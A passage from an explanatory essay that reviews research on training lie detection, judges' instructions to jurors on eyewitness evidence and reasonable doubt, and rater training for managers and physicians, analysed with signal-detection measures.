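In the first experiment, the placebo group was the most accurate and the group taught the research-backed signs was the least. The researchers then coded the speakers' behavior on the tapes. Three of the four research-backed signs differed between truths and lies, but in the opposite direction from what the course had taught.

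The tapes showed only two speakers, each telling some truths and some lies. Levine reports that the speakers differed from each other on seven of the eight signs, by as much as 2.7 standard deviations. The signs that distinguished truths from lies did so by at most 0.35 standard deviations. An observer who relies on these signs will therefore mostly detect differences between the speakers rather than lies.

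The placebo group's advantage did not appear again in the second experiment. In the final experiment, the researchers taught people the signs that distinguished truths from lies on the test tapes. A police instructor could not do this, because it requires knowing in advance who is lying. People who learned these signs still judged only 58% of the statements correctly, compared with 56% after placebo training and 50% with no training. Both courses made people call more statements lies. Without the placebo group, the researchers would have credited the real signs with a gain of eight percentage points, even though the made-up course produced a gain of six.

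But placebo courses don't reliably help either. Hauch and colleagues pooled five experiments that used bogus training or bogus feedback and found an average gain of 0.15 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Without Levine's final experiment, the average was 0.03. The attention that comes with being trained could therefore explain a gain in any one study, but probably not all the gains researchers have reported.

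A later trial tested a commercial tool that teaches people to recognize micro-expressions, which are very brief facial expressions that some psychologists think reveal hidden emotions. In *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 90 people to train with the tool, take a bogus course, or have no training. Each person then judged five videos. Those who trained with the tool did no better than the other two groups, and overall accuracy was slightly below chance. With so few judgments, the trial could have missed a gain of a few percentage points, but it doesn't support claims of a large one.

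### Evidence that some training works

Hauch and colleagues provide the best evidence that training helps. They combined 30 studies with 3,614 participants, most of them students, and found that training raised accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations. Levine puts the usual gain at four or five percentage points, or roughly one more correct answer in 20. The true effect may be smaller, since the average gain was 0.37 standard deviations in published studies and 0.20 in unpublished ones.

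The gain was mainly in recognizing lies. In the 11 studies that reported lies and truths separately, training improved judgments of lies by 0.42 and judgments of truths by only 0.06. Ten of these studies also stated what the course was meant to help people find:

| Signs taught | Gain in judging lies | Gain in judging truths |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of lying (6 studies) | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| Signs of truth (4 studies) | 0.25 | 0.78 |

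People mostly got better at finding what their instructor told them to look for. Hauch and colleagues say in their abstract that teaching signs of truth improved only how well people judged truths. The gain of 0.25 for lies is small and only just distinguishable from zero.

Part of this pattern comes from framing. Hauch and colleagues describe two experiments from 2009 in which Masip and others taught some people worthless signs of lying and other people worthless signs of honesty. The first group gave more verdicts of lying, and the second gave more verdicts of honesty. Since the signs were worthless in both cases, the choice of topic was enough to shift the response criterion.

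But a moved criterion can't be the whole explanation. If training only made people more suspicious, they would catch more lies but also wrongly accuse more honest speakers, much as the factory inspector did after the talk about costs. In Levine's averages, training raised the share of lies caught from 49% to 55% and lowered the share of truths recognized from 58% to 56%, which implies that d' rose from about 0.18 to 0.28. The change of criterion alone would account for about four of the six extra points on lies, and better discrimination for the other two. So trainees do seem to learn something, though much less than the rise in lies caught would suggest.

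Courses that focused on what people say improved accuracy by 0.65 standard deviations, compared with 0.28 for courses on demeanor and voice. Several of the courses on what people say drew on a list of 19 criteria for judging whether a statement comes from real memory. For example, a true account is more likely to have a logical structure, plenty of detail and spontaneous corrections. Truthful people also admit more often that they can't remember something, although some interrogators learn to distrust qualified answers.

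Most of the content courses taught signs of truth, while the demeanor courses taught signs of lying, so the studies can't fully separate the effect of teaching content rather than demeanor from the effect of teaching signs of truth rather than lying. An accuracy gain of 0.65 would still be hard to get from framing alone, because with a d' of 0.2 and equal numbers of truths and lies, no choice of criterion gives more than about 54% correct.

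Hauch and colleagues report that a 2009 study by Blair found a very large gain of 1.26 even for training in the Reid technique, using interviews from actual theft cases instead of mock crimes. Observers who learned only about demeanor and voice did worse than untrained ones, so the benefit may have come from the verbal signs. Actual cases are more realistic, but researchers can rarely be certain who was lying in them. If they rely on confessions to decide, they may be scoring trainees against the results of the same kind of interrogation.

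Officers may gain more from asking better questions than from watching more closely. Levine describes a 2014 randomized trial at international airports in which security agents took two weeks of training. Agents trained to look for suspicious signs caught 3% of the mock passengers sent by the researchers. Agents trained to question passengers and test the content of their answers caught about two thirds. These figures cover only the mock passengers, and agents could also catch more of them by challenging more people overall. But questioning gives agents evidence they cannot get from posture, because a false story may break down when the passenger has to add to it.

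Telling trainees only whether each judgment was right did little. Hauch and colleagues found a gain of 0.19 from feedback alone, and almost none after they removed one unusual study. A trainee who hears "wrong" doesn't learn which part of the statement should have revealed the lie. Three studies that combined feedback with specific signs of lying found gains between 0.49 and 1.50. Police departments would struggle to provide such feedback from their own files, because they would first have to find cases where evidence other than the suspect's confession had established the truth.

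## Jurors instructed by judges

Jurors usually decide only one case, and much of their training is the instructions the judge reads to them. Some instructions explain how to weigh a type of evidence, such as eyewitness testimony, and others explain how much proof jurors should demand before they convict. Researchers can study both kinds by showing people the same mock trial and changing only the judge's words.

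### Warnings about eyewitnesses

*Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context* (Helm and Chen, 2025) reports that by May 2025 the US National Registry of Exonerations listed 3,676 exonerations since 1989, 995 of which involved a mistaken identification by a witness. It also cites a 2011 survey in which 63% of the public, but none of the experts, agreed that memory works like a video camera.

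Since the 1970s, many American judges have read jurors a short warning about eyewitness testimony, named after the 1972 case *United States v. Telfaire*. The judge reminds jurors to consider whether the witness had a good opportunity to see the offender, made the identification from their own memory, and has been consistent. In 2014 this was still the most widely used eyewitness instruction in the country, according to *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error*.

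Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015), in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, describe an early test of the warning by the psychologist Edith Greene. Her mock jurors watched a trial in which the identification was either strong or weak. The warning reduced the conviction rate from 41% to 7% when the identification was strong. When it was weak, the rate was 3% with or without the warning. Jurors distinguished strong evidence from weak quite well without the warning, but mostly failed to with it. Greene then rewrote the warning in simpler language, and it again made jurors more skeptical without making them more sensitive to the strength of the evidence. In an experiment by Cutler, Dexter and Penrod, the warning had neither effect.

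One possible reason is that the Telfaire warning contains very little information. A juror who hears that the witness's opportunity to see the offender matters still doesn't know how much difference a weapon or a bad lineup makes. New Jersey's Supreme Court proposed a fuller instruction in *State v. Henderson* (2011), and the state's courts released it in July 2012. The judge explains that stress, distance, poor light or a visible weapon can make an identification less reliable. Jurors also learn that a lineup should include at least six people, and that an officer who knows who the suspect is may unintentionally reveal it to the witness. Barry Scheck of the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, predicted that the instructions would "revolutionize the way that juries scrutinize identification evidence."

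### Testing New Jersey's instruction

Papailiou and colleagues tested the instruction on 335 American adults recruited online. Each watched a mock trial lasting 30 to 40 minutes. The defendant was accused of robbing and murdering a gas station cashier, and the case depended on a witness who had picked him out of a set of photos.

In the strong version, the officer who showed the photos did not know which one was the suspect, warned the witness that the culprit might not be there, and used eight photos. In the weak version, the officer knew who the suspect was, gave no warning, used five photos, asked leading questions and confirmed the witness's choice afterward. About half the jurors in each version heard New Jersey's instruction. The rest heard a sparse one based on Florida's, with general questions such as whether the witness seemed to have an accurate memory.

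Of the jurors given the Florida instruction, 26% convicted when the identification was strong and 23% when it was weak. With the New Jersey instruction, the figures were 12% and 9%.

The instruction lowered convictions from 23% to 9% in the weak version, and by the same 14 points when the police had done everything right. If the researchers had tested only the weak version, they might have concluded that jurors had learned to recognize bad police work. But an instruction that taught jurors to tell good police work from bad would have lowered convictions much further in the weak version. That version broke rules the judge had just read out, such as the minimum of six photos, so jurors did not need fine judgment to apply them.

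However, the experiment was too small to rule out that the instruction helped jurors tell strong identifications from weak ones. Only about ten jurors who heard New Jersey's instruction convicted on the strong identification, and about seven on the weak one. The regression results imply a very wide 95% confidence interval, ranging from the instruction reducing the odds of conviction about four times as much for the weak lineup as for the strong one to reducing them about three times as much for the strong lineup. So Papailiou and colleagues have good evidence that the instruction made their jurors more skeptical, but weaker evidence that this was its only effect.

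Some people will welcome the skepticism anyway. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If an instruction makes every defendant, guilty or innocent, 14 percentage points less likely to be convicted, it does more good than harm by Blackstone's ratio unless guilty defendants outnumber innocent ones by more than ten to one. But reducing convictions alone would not require a judge to spend 15 minutes explaining the psychology of memory.

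The instruction's length may be part of the problem, since it took 15 minutes and the Florida instruction took about five. Papailiou and colleagues suggest that a long talk about mistaken witnesses might make jurors worry about mistakes in general, an effect that could shrink in a trial lasting several days. Jurors may also wonder why the judge is spending so long on the subject and conclude that the judge distrusts this particular witness. They would then be adopting what they take to be the judge's view instead of using the judge's information. Earlier research on expert witnesses fits this explanation. Cutler and colleagues found that an expert who testified for one side made jurors more sensitive, while a neutral expert only made them more skeptical, perhaps because people check a partisan's claims but accept an authority's.

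The jurors gave no sign of a problem. Whichever instructions they had heard, they rated their understanding of them at about 5.5 out of 6 and were equally confident in their verdicts.

Papailiou and colleagues propose letting judges leave out the warnings about lineups when the police have followed good procedure. In their experiment, this would have produced conviction rates of 26% with the strong identification and 9% with the weak one. But the judge would be assessing the lineup for the jurors, without making them any better at assessing lineups themselves, so the verdicts would be only as good as the judge's assessment.

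### Other tests of the same instruction

Later experiments did not consistently find that instructions reduced convictions. Dillon, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Henderson Instructions*, showed a trial to 468 adults and found that New Jersey's instruction made them more skeptical of the identification but did not change their verdicts. Jones, Bergold and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing the effectiveness of Henderson instructions and expert testimony*, tested several versions of the instruction on 452 people and found that none affected verdicts.

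These experiments also reflect better on jurors without instructions. In the study by Jones and colleagues, these jurors were already more likely to convict after a good lineup than after a bad one. They did not respond to the conditions in which the witness had seen the crime. Neither the instructions nor an expert changed that, and the expert only made jurors less likely to convict.

Real jurors also discuss the case, and one of them might remember something the others missed. *Eyewitnesses in the courtroom* (Bergold, Jones and colleagues, 2021) therefore had 79 juries of five to nine people watch a re-enacted trial for attempted rape and deliberate. The instruction did not change the verdicts of juries or of individual jurors. Again, juries convicted more often when the police had used good procedures, with or without the instruction. But they also convicted more often when conditions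 at the scene, such as the presence of a weapon, made the offender harder to identify. Because the 79 juries were divided among several versions of the trial, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

Together, these experiments leave it uncertain whether New Jersey's instruction reduces convictions. None found that it helped jurors tell good identifications from bad ones.

### A teaching aid that worked better

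Pawlenko, Safer, Wise and Holfeld got a much more encouraging result in *The Interview-Identification-Eyewitness Factor (I-I-Eye) Method for Analyzing Eyewitness Testimony* (2013). They randomly assigned 293 psychology students to one of three teaching aids and to a strong or weak eyewitness case. One aid was about jury duty, and another used the factors from an older Supreme Court case, *Neil v. Biggers*. The third, called I-I-Eye, had 24 slides on how to assess police interviews, identification procedures and the conditions in which the witness saw the crime. The students then read about a murder trial.

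With either of the first two aids, about 30% convicted whether the evidence was strong or weak. With I-I-Eye, 55% convicted on the strong evidence and 16% on the weak.

The table compares this result with the two earlier ones. The last column uses the formula for d', with convictions on strong evidence as hits and convictions on weak evidence as false alarms.

| Experiment and instruction | Convicted, strong identification | Convicted, weak identification | Difference in z |
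|---|---|---|---|
| Greene, no warning | 41% | 3% | 1.65 |
| Greene, Telfaire warning | 7% | 3% | 0.41 |
| Papailiou and colleagues, Florida instruction | 26% | 23% | 0.10 |
| Papailiou and colleagues, New Jersey instruction | 12% | 9% | 0.17 |
| Pawlenko and colleagues, other aids | about 30% | about 30% | about 0 |
| Pawlenko and colleagues, I-I-Eye | 55% | 16% | 1.12 |

Unlike either judicial instruction, the slides made students more willing to convict on strong evidence. The overall conviction rate barely changed, so the slides mostly improved students' sensitivity.

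I-I-Eye differed from New Jersey's instruction in several ways. The students saw slides instead of listening to a judge, and they saw them before the evidence, so they knew what to look for. The lesson also seemed to come from the researchers, which gave students no reason to take it as the court's opinion of the witness. Nobody can tell from these experiments which difference mattered. Papailiou and colleagues suggest having a judge present the slides and someone outside the trial present New Jersey's text.

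Some of I-I-Eye's developers ran this test, so it matters that another group has tried it. Saraiva, Bertoldo and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the evaluation of eyewitness evidence in legal decision‐making*, ran two experiments with more than 300 people each. The slides again helped people recognize strong cases but did little when the evidence was weak, which is disappointing because courts most want jurors to catch weak identifications.

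### Shorter instructions and expert witnesses

Rewriting the judge's instruction has had some success. Jones and Penrod (2018), in *Improving the effectiveness of the Henderson instruction safeguard against unreliable eyewitness identification*, modified New Jersey's instruction and found that their version made people more sensitive to the conditions in which the witness saw the crime. The original had no effect.

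In *Sensitizing jurors to eyewitness confidence using "reason-based" judicial instructions*, Garrett, Crozier and colleagues (2023) tested instructions that covered only one point. The judge briefly explained why jurors should disregard a witness's confidence in court and consider how confident the witness was at the lineup. Among 2,911 participants, those who also heard a direct statement of what to consider were better at telling reliable witnesses from unreliable ones. In *Keep it simple*, Lockamyeir, Carlson and colleagues (2023) found that part of New Jersey's instruction also helped people discount confidence in court, and that simple directions from an expert helped more.

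Jurors can probably apply one rule with a reason attached more easily than 15 minutes of instruction in psychology. But these experiments tested people on the point they had just learned, and the researchers decided which identifications counted as strong. Good research supports those decisions, but in a scripted trial there is no fact about whether the witness picked the right person, so a high score shows only that jurors can apply the instructor's standard.

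Helm and Chen used witnesses whose accuracy they knew. The witnesses had watched a video of someone stealing a laptop and then tried to pick the thief from six photos. Each of 487 American participants then watched four witnesses, two right and two wrong. Participants judged 78% of the correct identifications to be correct and 63% of the false ones to be false, which gives a sensitivity (d') of about 1.1 and a slight bias toward believing witnesses.

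Some of these people had first read a warning that a convincing witness may be wrong. Others had read that highly confident witnesses are right about 95% of the time on average and unconfident ones about 65%. Neither text reliably improved accuracy. The warning seemed to make people reject more identifications, both correct and incorrect, as a stricter criterion would, but the differences were not significant. The percentages may have been a poor guide in this experiment because only half the identifications were correct, and even the lowest figure was 65%.

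People who judged well tended to rely on what witnesses reported, such as how hard they had found the choice. Nonverbal cues and the amount of detail in the testimony were less useful.

Other recent tests of warnings have also been discouraging. In *Effects of Jury Warnings on Perceptions of Eyewitness Credibility and Defendant Guilt*, Pennekamp and Rubínová (2025) tried three increasingly detailed warnings about witnesses' confidence and found no sign that they influenced people's judgments. Some jurors may not take in a warning at all. In *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory* (January 2024), a judge's instruction about misinformation had no effect on memory errors or decisions. Only 6.5% of people mentioned it when asked to summarize the judge's instructions, and a quarter did not remember it even when asked directly.

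Expert testimony did better in *The Timing of Expert Testimony on Juror Assessments of Eyewitness Reliability* (2026), an experiment with 431 people that compared an expert who testified before the eyewitness, one who testified afterward, and no expert. The researchers expected early testimony to help jurors most, because they could apply it as they heard about the identification. Hearing an expert made people more sensitive to whether the lineup was fair, but hearing the expert early only added skepticism. The timing result counts against the idea that I-I-Eye worked because students saw it first. The gain in sensitivity conflicts with Jones and colleagues' finding that an expert produced only skepticism, so expert testimony is not a dependable remedy either.

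In *Judging Eyewitness Evidence*, Garrett (2020) would prefer to bar witnesses from identifying defendants in court and let them describe only what they saw at the scene and at the lineup. This would keep jurors from seeing, and overrating, a confident courtroom identification.

### The threshold for guilt

An instruction on reasonable doubt is different because judges use it to set jurors' response criterion, which is how strong the evidence must be before they convict. The instruction fails only if it sets that criterion too high or too low.

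The US Supreme Court held in 1970 that the Constitution forbids a criminal conviction without proof beyond a reasonable doubt, but judges may explain that standard to jurors in their own words. Wisconsin judges who used the state's standard instruction defined reasonable doubt at some length, told jurors to give the defendant the benefit of it, and ended by saying, "you are not to search for doubt. You are to search for the truth."

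Defendants have objected to instructions that tell jurors to search for the truth, because a juror who does so may choose the more likely of two stories. That is the standard for civil cases, where any probability over 50% is enough. Appeals courts in many states have heard similar complaints and have often conceded that such wording is undesirable, but assumed that jurors would follow the rest of the instruction.

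Cicchini, a criminal defense lawyer, and White, a psychologist, tested that assumption in *Truth or Doubt* (2016). They had 298 eligible participants, recruited online, read about a man whom a 15-year-old accused of touching her over her clothes. He denied it, and there was no other witness or physical evidence.

The conviction rate was 16% among jurors who read only the instruction on reasonable doubt, and 29% among those who read the same instruction with fourteen words about doubt and truth added at the end. It was 30% among jurors who read the lines about doubt and truth but nothing about reasonable doubt. The added words had apparently undone the effect of explaining reasonable doubt.

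The next year, Cicchini and White, in *Testing the Impact of Criminal Jury Instructions on Verdicts*, repeated the comparison with 248 people, a new case involving two adults at a party, and a much shorter explanation of reasonable doubt. Without the extra lines, 23% convicted; with them, 33% did. They reported a p-value of 0.033 from a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.066, so the second experiment is not very convincing alone. Pooling the two experiments gives conviction rates of 20% and 31%. The true difference is unlikely to be zero and could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 20 percentage points.

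Jurors in the second experiment also reported what they thought the instruction meant. Of those who had read only about reasonable doubt, 15% thought they could convict even if they had a reasonable doubt, as did 28% of those who had also read the extra lines. Jurors who believed this convicted 54% of the time, compared with 21% for everyone else.

Cicchini and White conclude that the extra lines cause the misunderstanding, which then causes convictions. I think this goes too far. Jurors answered the question after giving their verdicts, so some who had voted guilty may have picked the answer that justified their verdict. The wrong answer also mentioned a "search for the truth", which would have sounded familiar only to those who had read the extra lines. Even if the belief affects verdicts as much as they suppose, a 13-percentage-point increase in the share of jurors holding it would raise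 the conviction rate by only about 4 points, less than half the difference they found.

It is also unclear which part of the instruction causes the problem. Bauer, who accepts that the experiments show a flaw in the instruction, argues on a blog that the main fault may be the order not to search for doubt. Cicchini and White always tested that order together with the order to search for the truth, so their results can't separate the effects of the two. The committee that writes Wisconsin's instructions has suggested an optional alternative that keeps the search for truth, drops the order not to search for doubt, and still gives the defendant the benefit of any remaining reasonable doubt. Another experiment could usefully include this version as a third condition.

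### What makes an instruction faulty

Cicchini and White's first case was fictional, so there is no fact about whether the man touched the child. Even if the case were real and the answer known, the right threshold would depend on how bad each kind of error is, as it did for the factory inspector.

Suppose a wrongful conviction is *w* times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and a juror thinks the probability of guilt is *p*. Convicting risks a harm of *w*(1 − *p*), and acquitting risks a harm of *p*. Convicting is therefore better only when

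*p* > *w* / (*w* + 1)

With Blackstone's ratio of ten to one, a juror should convict only if the probability of guilt is above about 91%. If convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. No experiment on jurors can determine the right value of *w*, so experiments can't establish either 16% or 29% as the correct conviction rate.

Even the instruction that produced the lower figure, 16%, is flawed. It contains three other common features of such instructions that Cicchini criticizes in *Instructing Jurors on Reasonable Doubt*, including the comparison with important decisions in a juror's own life.

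An instruction can still be faulty if it leads jurors to apply a standard other than the legal one. A juror who thinks it is acceptable to convict despite a reasonable doubt is mistaken about the law, whatever the defendant did. The rise from 15% to 28% in the share who believed this would therefore be better evidence of a fault than the rise in convictions, if the question had been fairer. The third group in the first experiment provides another check, because an explanation of reasonable doubt is not working if jurors convict as often with it as without it.

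Courts have sometimes found faults in jury instructions by reading the text. In 1990 the US Supreme Court rejected a Louisiana instruction that equated reasonable doubt with "grave uncertainty", because jurors could have concluded that smaller doubts did not count.

In 2019 the Wisconsin Supreme Court declined to rely on Cicchini and White's experiments in *State v. Trammell*, an appeal by a man convicted of armed robbery. It objected that social scientists had not reviewed either article before publication, that the participants read summaries alone instead of attending a trial and deliberating, and that each experiment used only one set of facts. It also noted that nobody had watched the participants to see whether they paid attention. The court upheld the instruction, although two justices asked the committee to consider changing it, according to On Point's *SCOW rejects challenges to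 JI-140*.

The legal test made it hard for Trammell to win with the experiments, because he had to show a reasonable likelihood, not just a possibility, that his jury had applied too low a standard. If the two extra sentences change the vote of about one juror in eight, that is little evidence about any particular jury. A committee that writes instructions for thousands of future trials could reasonably drop the sentences on much weaker evidence than Trammell needed, especially since Cicchini and White found no court that considered such language necessary.

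Other states have changed their wording amid similar disputes. Colorado used to define a reasonable doubt as one that would make people hesitate in important matters. It now defines proof beyond a reasonable doubt as proof that leaves jurors "firmly convinced" of guilt (Law Week Colorado, *Colorado Supreme Court Updates “Reasonable Doubt” Instructions in Annual Report*). The state public defender's office told reporters that the change would lessen the burden of proof in jurors' minds (The Denver Gazette, 2023), a prediction that an experiment like Cicchini and White's could test. Appeals judges have since upheld the new wording, though one panel criticized the committee that wrote it for initially leaving out that jurors may consider a lack of evidence (Colorado Politics, 2025). Michigan's Committee on Model Criminal Jury Instructions also added the "firmly convinced" definition, in *Presumption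 of Innocence, Burden of Proof, and Reasonable Doubt* (2024).

### From online jurors to real juries

The Wisconsin court was right that people reading at home differ from a jury. In Cicchini and White's first experiment, six people finished in under two minutes, when the average was nearly 14, and about a third could not correctly identify the burden-of-proof instruction they had read. Of the 504 people who started Papailiou and colleagues' experiment, 143 dropped out, most of them during the video. Random assignment protects the comparison from much of this, provided the same kinds of people drop out of each group. Careless reading would usually make two instructions look more alike, so it is a poor explanation for the difference that Cicchini and White found and a better one for some of the experiments that found no difference.

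Deliberation could make an instruction matter more or less. Cicchini and White cite the prevailing view that whichever side has a majority at the start usually wins. If so, the extra lines would rarely have mattered in their first case. Assuming that jurors make up their minds independently, about one 12-person jury in 1,000 would start with a majority for guilt when 16% of potential jurors favor conviction. At 29%, about three in 100 would.

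The same change of criterion would have a much larger effect in a closer case. If 45% of jurors would convict without the extra lines, the same shift in z would raise this to about 62%, and the share of juries starting with a majority for guilt would rise from about 26% to 72%.

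## Managers and physicians trained to rate performance

A defendant either robbed a gas station or didn't, even if the jury never learns which, but whether an employee's leadership deserves a 3 or a 4 out of 5 depends partly on what the employer means by leadership. Employers still want different managers to give an employee the same rating, because they use ratings to choose whom to promote. Medical schools use similar ratings to decide which students may become doctors.

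Psychologists have studied rater training since at least 1948. *Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness via Performance Schema Accuracy* (Gorman, 2008) describes a 1948 report which found that US Army officers rated their soldiers better after learning what each part of the evaluation scale meant. Most later research concerns two kinds of course, one that warns raters about common errors and one that teaches them a shared standard of good and bad performance.

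### Warnings about rating errors

The early courses taught raters to look for suspicious patterns in their own scores, such as *halo* and *leniency*. Halo is letting a single impression affect every score, as when liking an employee's sales figures leads a manager to give high marks for teamwork and planning too. Leniency is giving nearly everyone high marks. An instructor might draw a chart of scores bunched at the top of the scale, explain that it showed leniency, and encourage the group to produce scores closer to a bell curve.

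These courses often changed the scores. Latham, Wexley and Pursell (1975), in *Training Managers to Minimize Rating Errors in the Observation of Behavior*, randomly assigned 60 managers in a large corporation to a workshop, a group discussion or a control group. Six months later, the managers rated videotaped job candidates. According to Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, the workshop method sharply reduced halo and the influence of first impressions. She also describes a study in which a short lecture telling 90 managers not to cluster their scores was enough to reduce rating errors.

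A rater can show less halo and still be less accurate. Suppose an employee deserves a 4 on all five parts of the job. A manager who gives five 4s is exactly right, though the scores look like severe halo. If the manager then takes a course and gives 5, 4, 4, 3 and 2, the scores no longer show halo, but three of the five are wrong.

In *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (Borman, 1979), 123 college students rated actors who performed two jobs from scripts. Training reduced halo, more for one job than the other, but did not improve accuracy. Pulakos cites an estimate from four studies that halo and accuracy shared about 8% of their variance, a positive correlation of about 0.28. Raters who showed more halo were therefore slightly more accurate.

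Pulakos then compared error training with a course that taught raters what to look for in the people they were rating. She randomly assigned 108 people to one course, the other, both or neither. Error training reduced halo but had no effect on leniency or accuracy. The second course raised accuracy and reduced leniency, although it didn't warn raters about leniency. People who took both courses were less accurate than people who took only the second course. She attributes this to error training drawing raters' attention away from the employee and toward their own scoring.

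### Frame-of-reference training

In 1981 Bernardin and Buckley proposed *frame-of-reference training* as a replacement for error training. The new training aims to get all raters to judge performance by the same standard. Researchers used a 45-minute version in four experiments between 2007 and 2012, with 471 students at three American universities. The students were going to rate executives on five dimensions: analysis, decisiveness, leadership, confrontation and interpersonal sensitivity.

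The trainer first read out the definition of each dimension and the descriptions attached to points on the scale, then discussed behavior that illustrated different levels. On the leadership dimension, for example, an executive might get credit for stating the purpose of a meeting and asking the employee for input. Next, the students watched a practice video of someone who did well on some dimensions and badly on others. They rated the person and discussed their ratings, which everyone could see on a whiteboard. Finally, the trainer gave the target score for each dimension and explained why the person deserved it.

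A control group also heard the definitions but spent the rest of the time watching a general video about assessing performance. Both groups then rated two executives, each filmed for about 15 minutes in a meeting with someone playing a subordinate.

Frame-of-reference training has a much better record than error training. *Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) combined the existing research. According to Gorman, it found that frame-of-reference training raised accuracy by an average of 0.83 standard deviations compared with a control group or no training. If accuracy follows a normal curve, the average trained rater is more accurate than about 80% of untrained ones. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) included more than four times as many studies. It confirmed that the training works, but found that the gain depends on how researchers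 measure accuracy.

Two of the measures are easy to confuse. *Distance accuracy* is the average gap between a rater's scores and the "true scores", which are usually scores that experts have agreed on:

distance = sum of |rating − true score| / number of people rated

*Differential accuracy* is the correlation between a rater's scores and the true scores across the people rated, calculated separately for each dimension. A rater who scores everyone one point too high has a distance of 1 but a perfect correlation. Uniform harshness or generosity therefore doesn't affect differential accuracy, much as a change of criterion doesn't affect d'. Roch and colleagues found some of the largest gains on a measure of this kind, so the training does more than make raters stricter.

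It is less clear which part of the course improves accuracy. *Rater training* (McCusker and Hauenstein, 2017) argues that earlier control groups were too weak, which made it easy to show an improvement. With a more carefully designed control group, the study found that practice ratings improved accuracy and that feedback on those ratings improved it further. In the usual course, this feedback includes hearing the target score. The content of the training made raters agree more but did not make them more accurate than the control group.

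### Where the true scores come from

In the four experiments with 471 students, the experts were three graduate students in psychology with an average of three years' experience as assessors. They rated each video separately and then met to agree on a single set of scores. For leadership, they gave the weaker executive 2.7 out of 5 and the stronger one 3.7. These scores could be wrong, as can the gold labels used in AI annotation.

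Suppose a company's experts believe that good leaders dominate meetings, but the teams that do best over the next year have managers who ask questions and listen. The company trains one rater in the experts' standard and compares that rater's scores with an untrained rater's.

| Manager on the video | Experts' "true score" | Score that fits the team's later results | Untrained rater | Trained rater |
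|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks over the staff | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Sometimes talks, sometimes listens | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Asks questions and listens | 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Average distance from the experts' scores | | | 1.33 | 0 |
| Average distance from the scores that fit the results | | | 0.67 | 2 |

Training has made the rater perfectly accurate by the usual measure. But the trained rater's scores are three times as far from the teams' results as the untrained rater's, and they reverse the best and worst managers.

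Gorman's own experiment can't rule this out. He found that trained raters organized their ideas about performance more like the experts did, and that raters whose ideas were closer to the experts' gave more accurate ratings. Successful teaching would produce both results whether or not the experts understood leadership.

Sulsky and Balzer raised three objections to true scores in 1988: researchers produce the scores in different ways, the experts often disagree, and the procedure may not produce what researchers mean by a true score. For instance, a panel's consensus is the score all its members could accept, which may differ from how well the person performed. Other critics add that an accuracy score is the difference between two numbers, and such differences tend to be unreliable.

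True scores depend much less on experts' opinions about good management when the experts count behaviors instead of judging effectiveness. In *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats*, Pulakos (1984) used two kinds of scale to rate videotaped managers. One measured how effective a manager was, and the other recorded how many times the manager did certain things, such as responding to the subordinate in a particular way. Ten experts studied the scripts before making the counts, and all ten agreed on 76% of the items.

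She randomly assigned 144 students to one of the two scales and to one of three sessions: training in a shared standard of effectiveness, training in spotting and counting behavior, or an unrelated role-play. Training in the shared standard produced the most accurate ratings of effectiveness, but only the training in counting improved the counts.

This fits the circularity objection well, since frame-of-reference training helped only when accuracy was measured against the experts' evaluation. However, each group had just 24 students, and the larger body of research is more favorable to the training. Roch and colleagues found that it also did especially well on behavioral accuracy, which concerns what raters observed rather than how good they thought it was.

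### Results the instructor did not supply

The best reply to the objection is that trained raters also do better when their ratings are compared with measures the trainer did not set. Gorman cites a 2002 study by Schleicher and others, in which 122 assessors rated 58 people. Frame-of-reference training improved criterion-related validity, meaning that the ratings corresponded more closely to a separate measure of performance. Training in a mistaken standard, like the company's in the example, should have had the opposite effect.

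How much this proves depends on the separate measure. Sales figures or staff turnover would be a stronger check than a supervisor's opinion, because supervisors may share the experts' mistaken ideas about what a good manager looks like.

The experiments with 471 students provide another check because researchers already had reason to think one of the two executives was better. The difference between the executives accounted for 55% of the variation in the trained students' ratings, compared with 34% in the control group's. Trained students gave the weaker executive lower marks than the control group did on five of six scores, including an overall rating, but gave the stronger executive about the same marks. If training had only made students harsher, both executives would have received lower marks.

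That is good evidence that the trained students distinguished better between these two people. But with only two people to rate, the students may have responded to another difference between them, such as age or attractiveness. Also, only the trained students saw a practice video.

One executive counted as stronger because assessors had rated him or her above average, and the other below average, at a real assessment center, where candidates do exercises that simulate a job. Those assessors had no part in training the students, but they routinely judged people on the same five dimensions. The experiments therefore show that 45 minutes of training can make students agree more with professionals, but they do not show whether the professionals can recognize a good manager.

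This may satisfy an employer who only wants managers to apply the company's standard, but an employee who is denied a promotion because of that standard has reason to ask whether it predicts anything.

### Trials with physicians

Senior physicians regularly watch trainees examine patients and rate what they see. Unlike most students who serve as raters in laboratory studies, these physicians know the work well and have their own ideas about how to do it.

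In a trial published in 2004, Holmboe and others randomly assigned physicians to either a four-day workshop that included frame-of-reference training or no workshop. Yeates, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the influence of video-based benchmarking (VBB) on examiner variability*, report that the trained physicians became stricter but the range of their scores changed little. Vergis, Leung and Roberston (2020), in *Rater Training in Medical Education*, describe the trial more favorably, as showing better agreement that lasted eight months. Neither result shows that the stricter scores were more accurate.

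A Mayo Clinic trial published in 2009 was more discouraging. It randomly assigned 31 physicians to attend a workshop immediately or later. The workshop included error training, frame-of-reference training and practice in observing behavior. The physicians rated videotaped encounters between trainees and patients before the workshop and four weeks after it. Agreement, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.40 to 0.43 among those who had attended and from 0.43 to 0.53 among those still waiting. The difference was not statistically significant, and accuracy did not improve.

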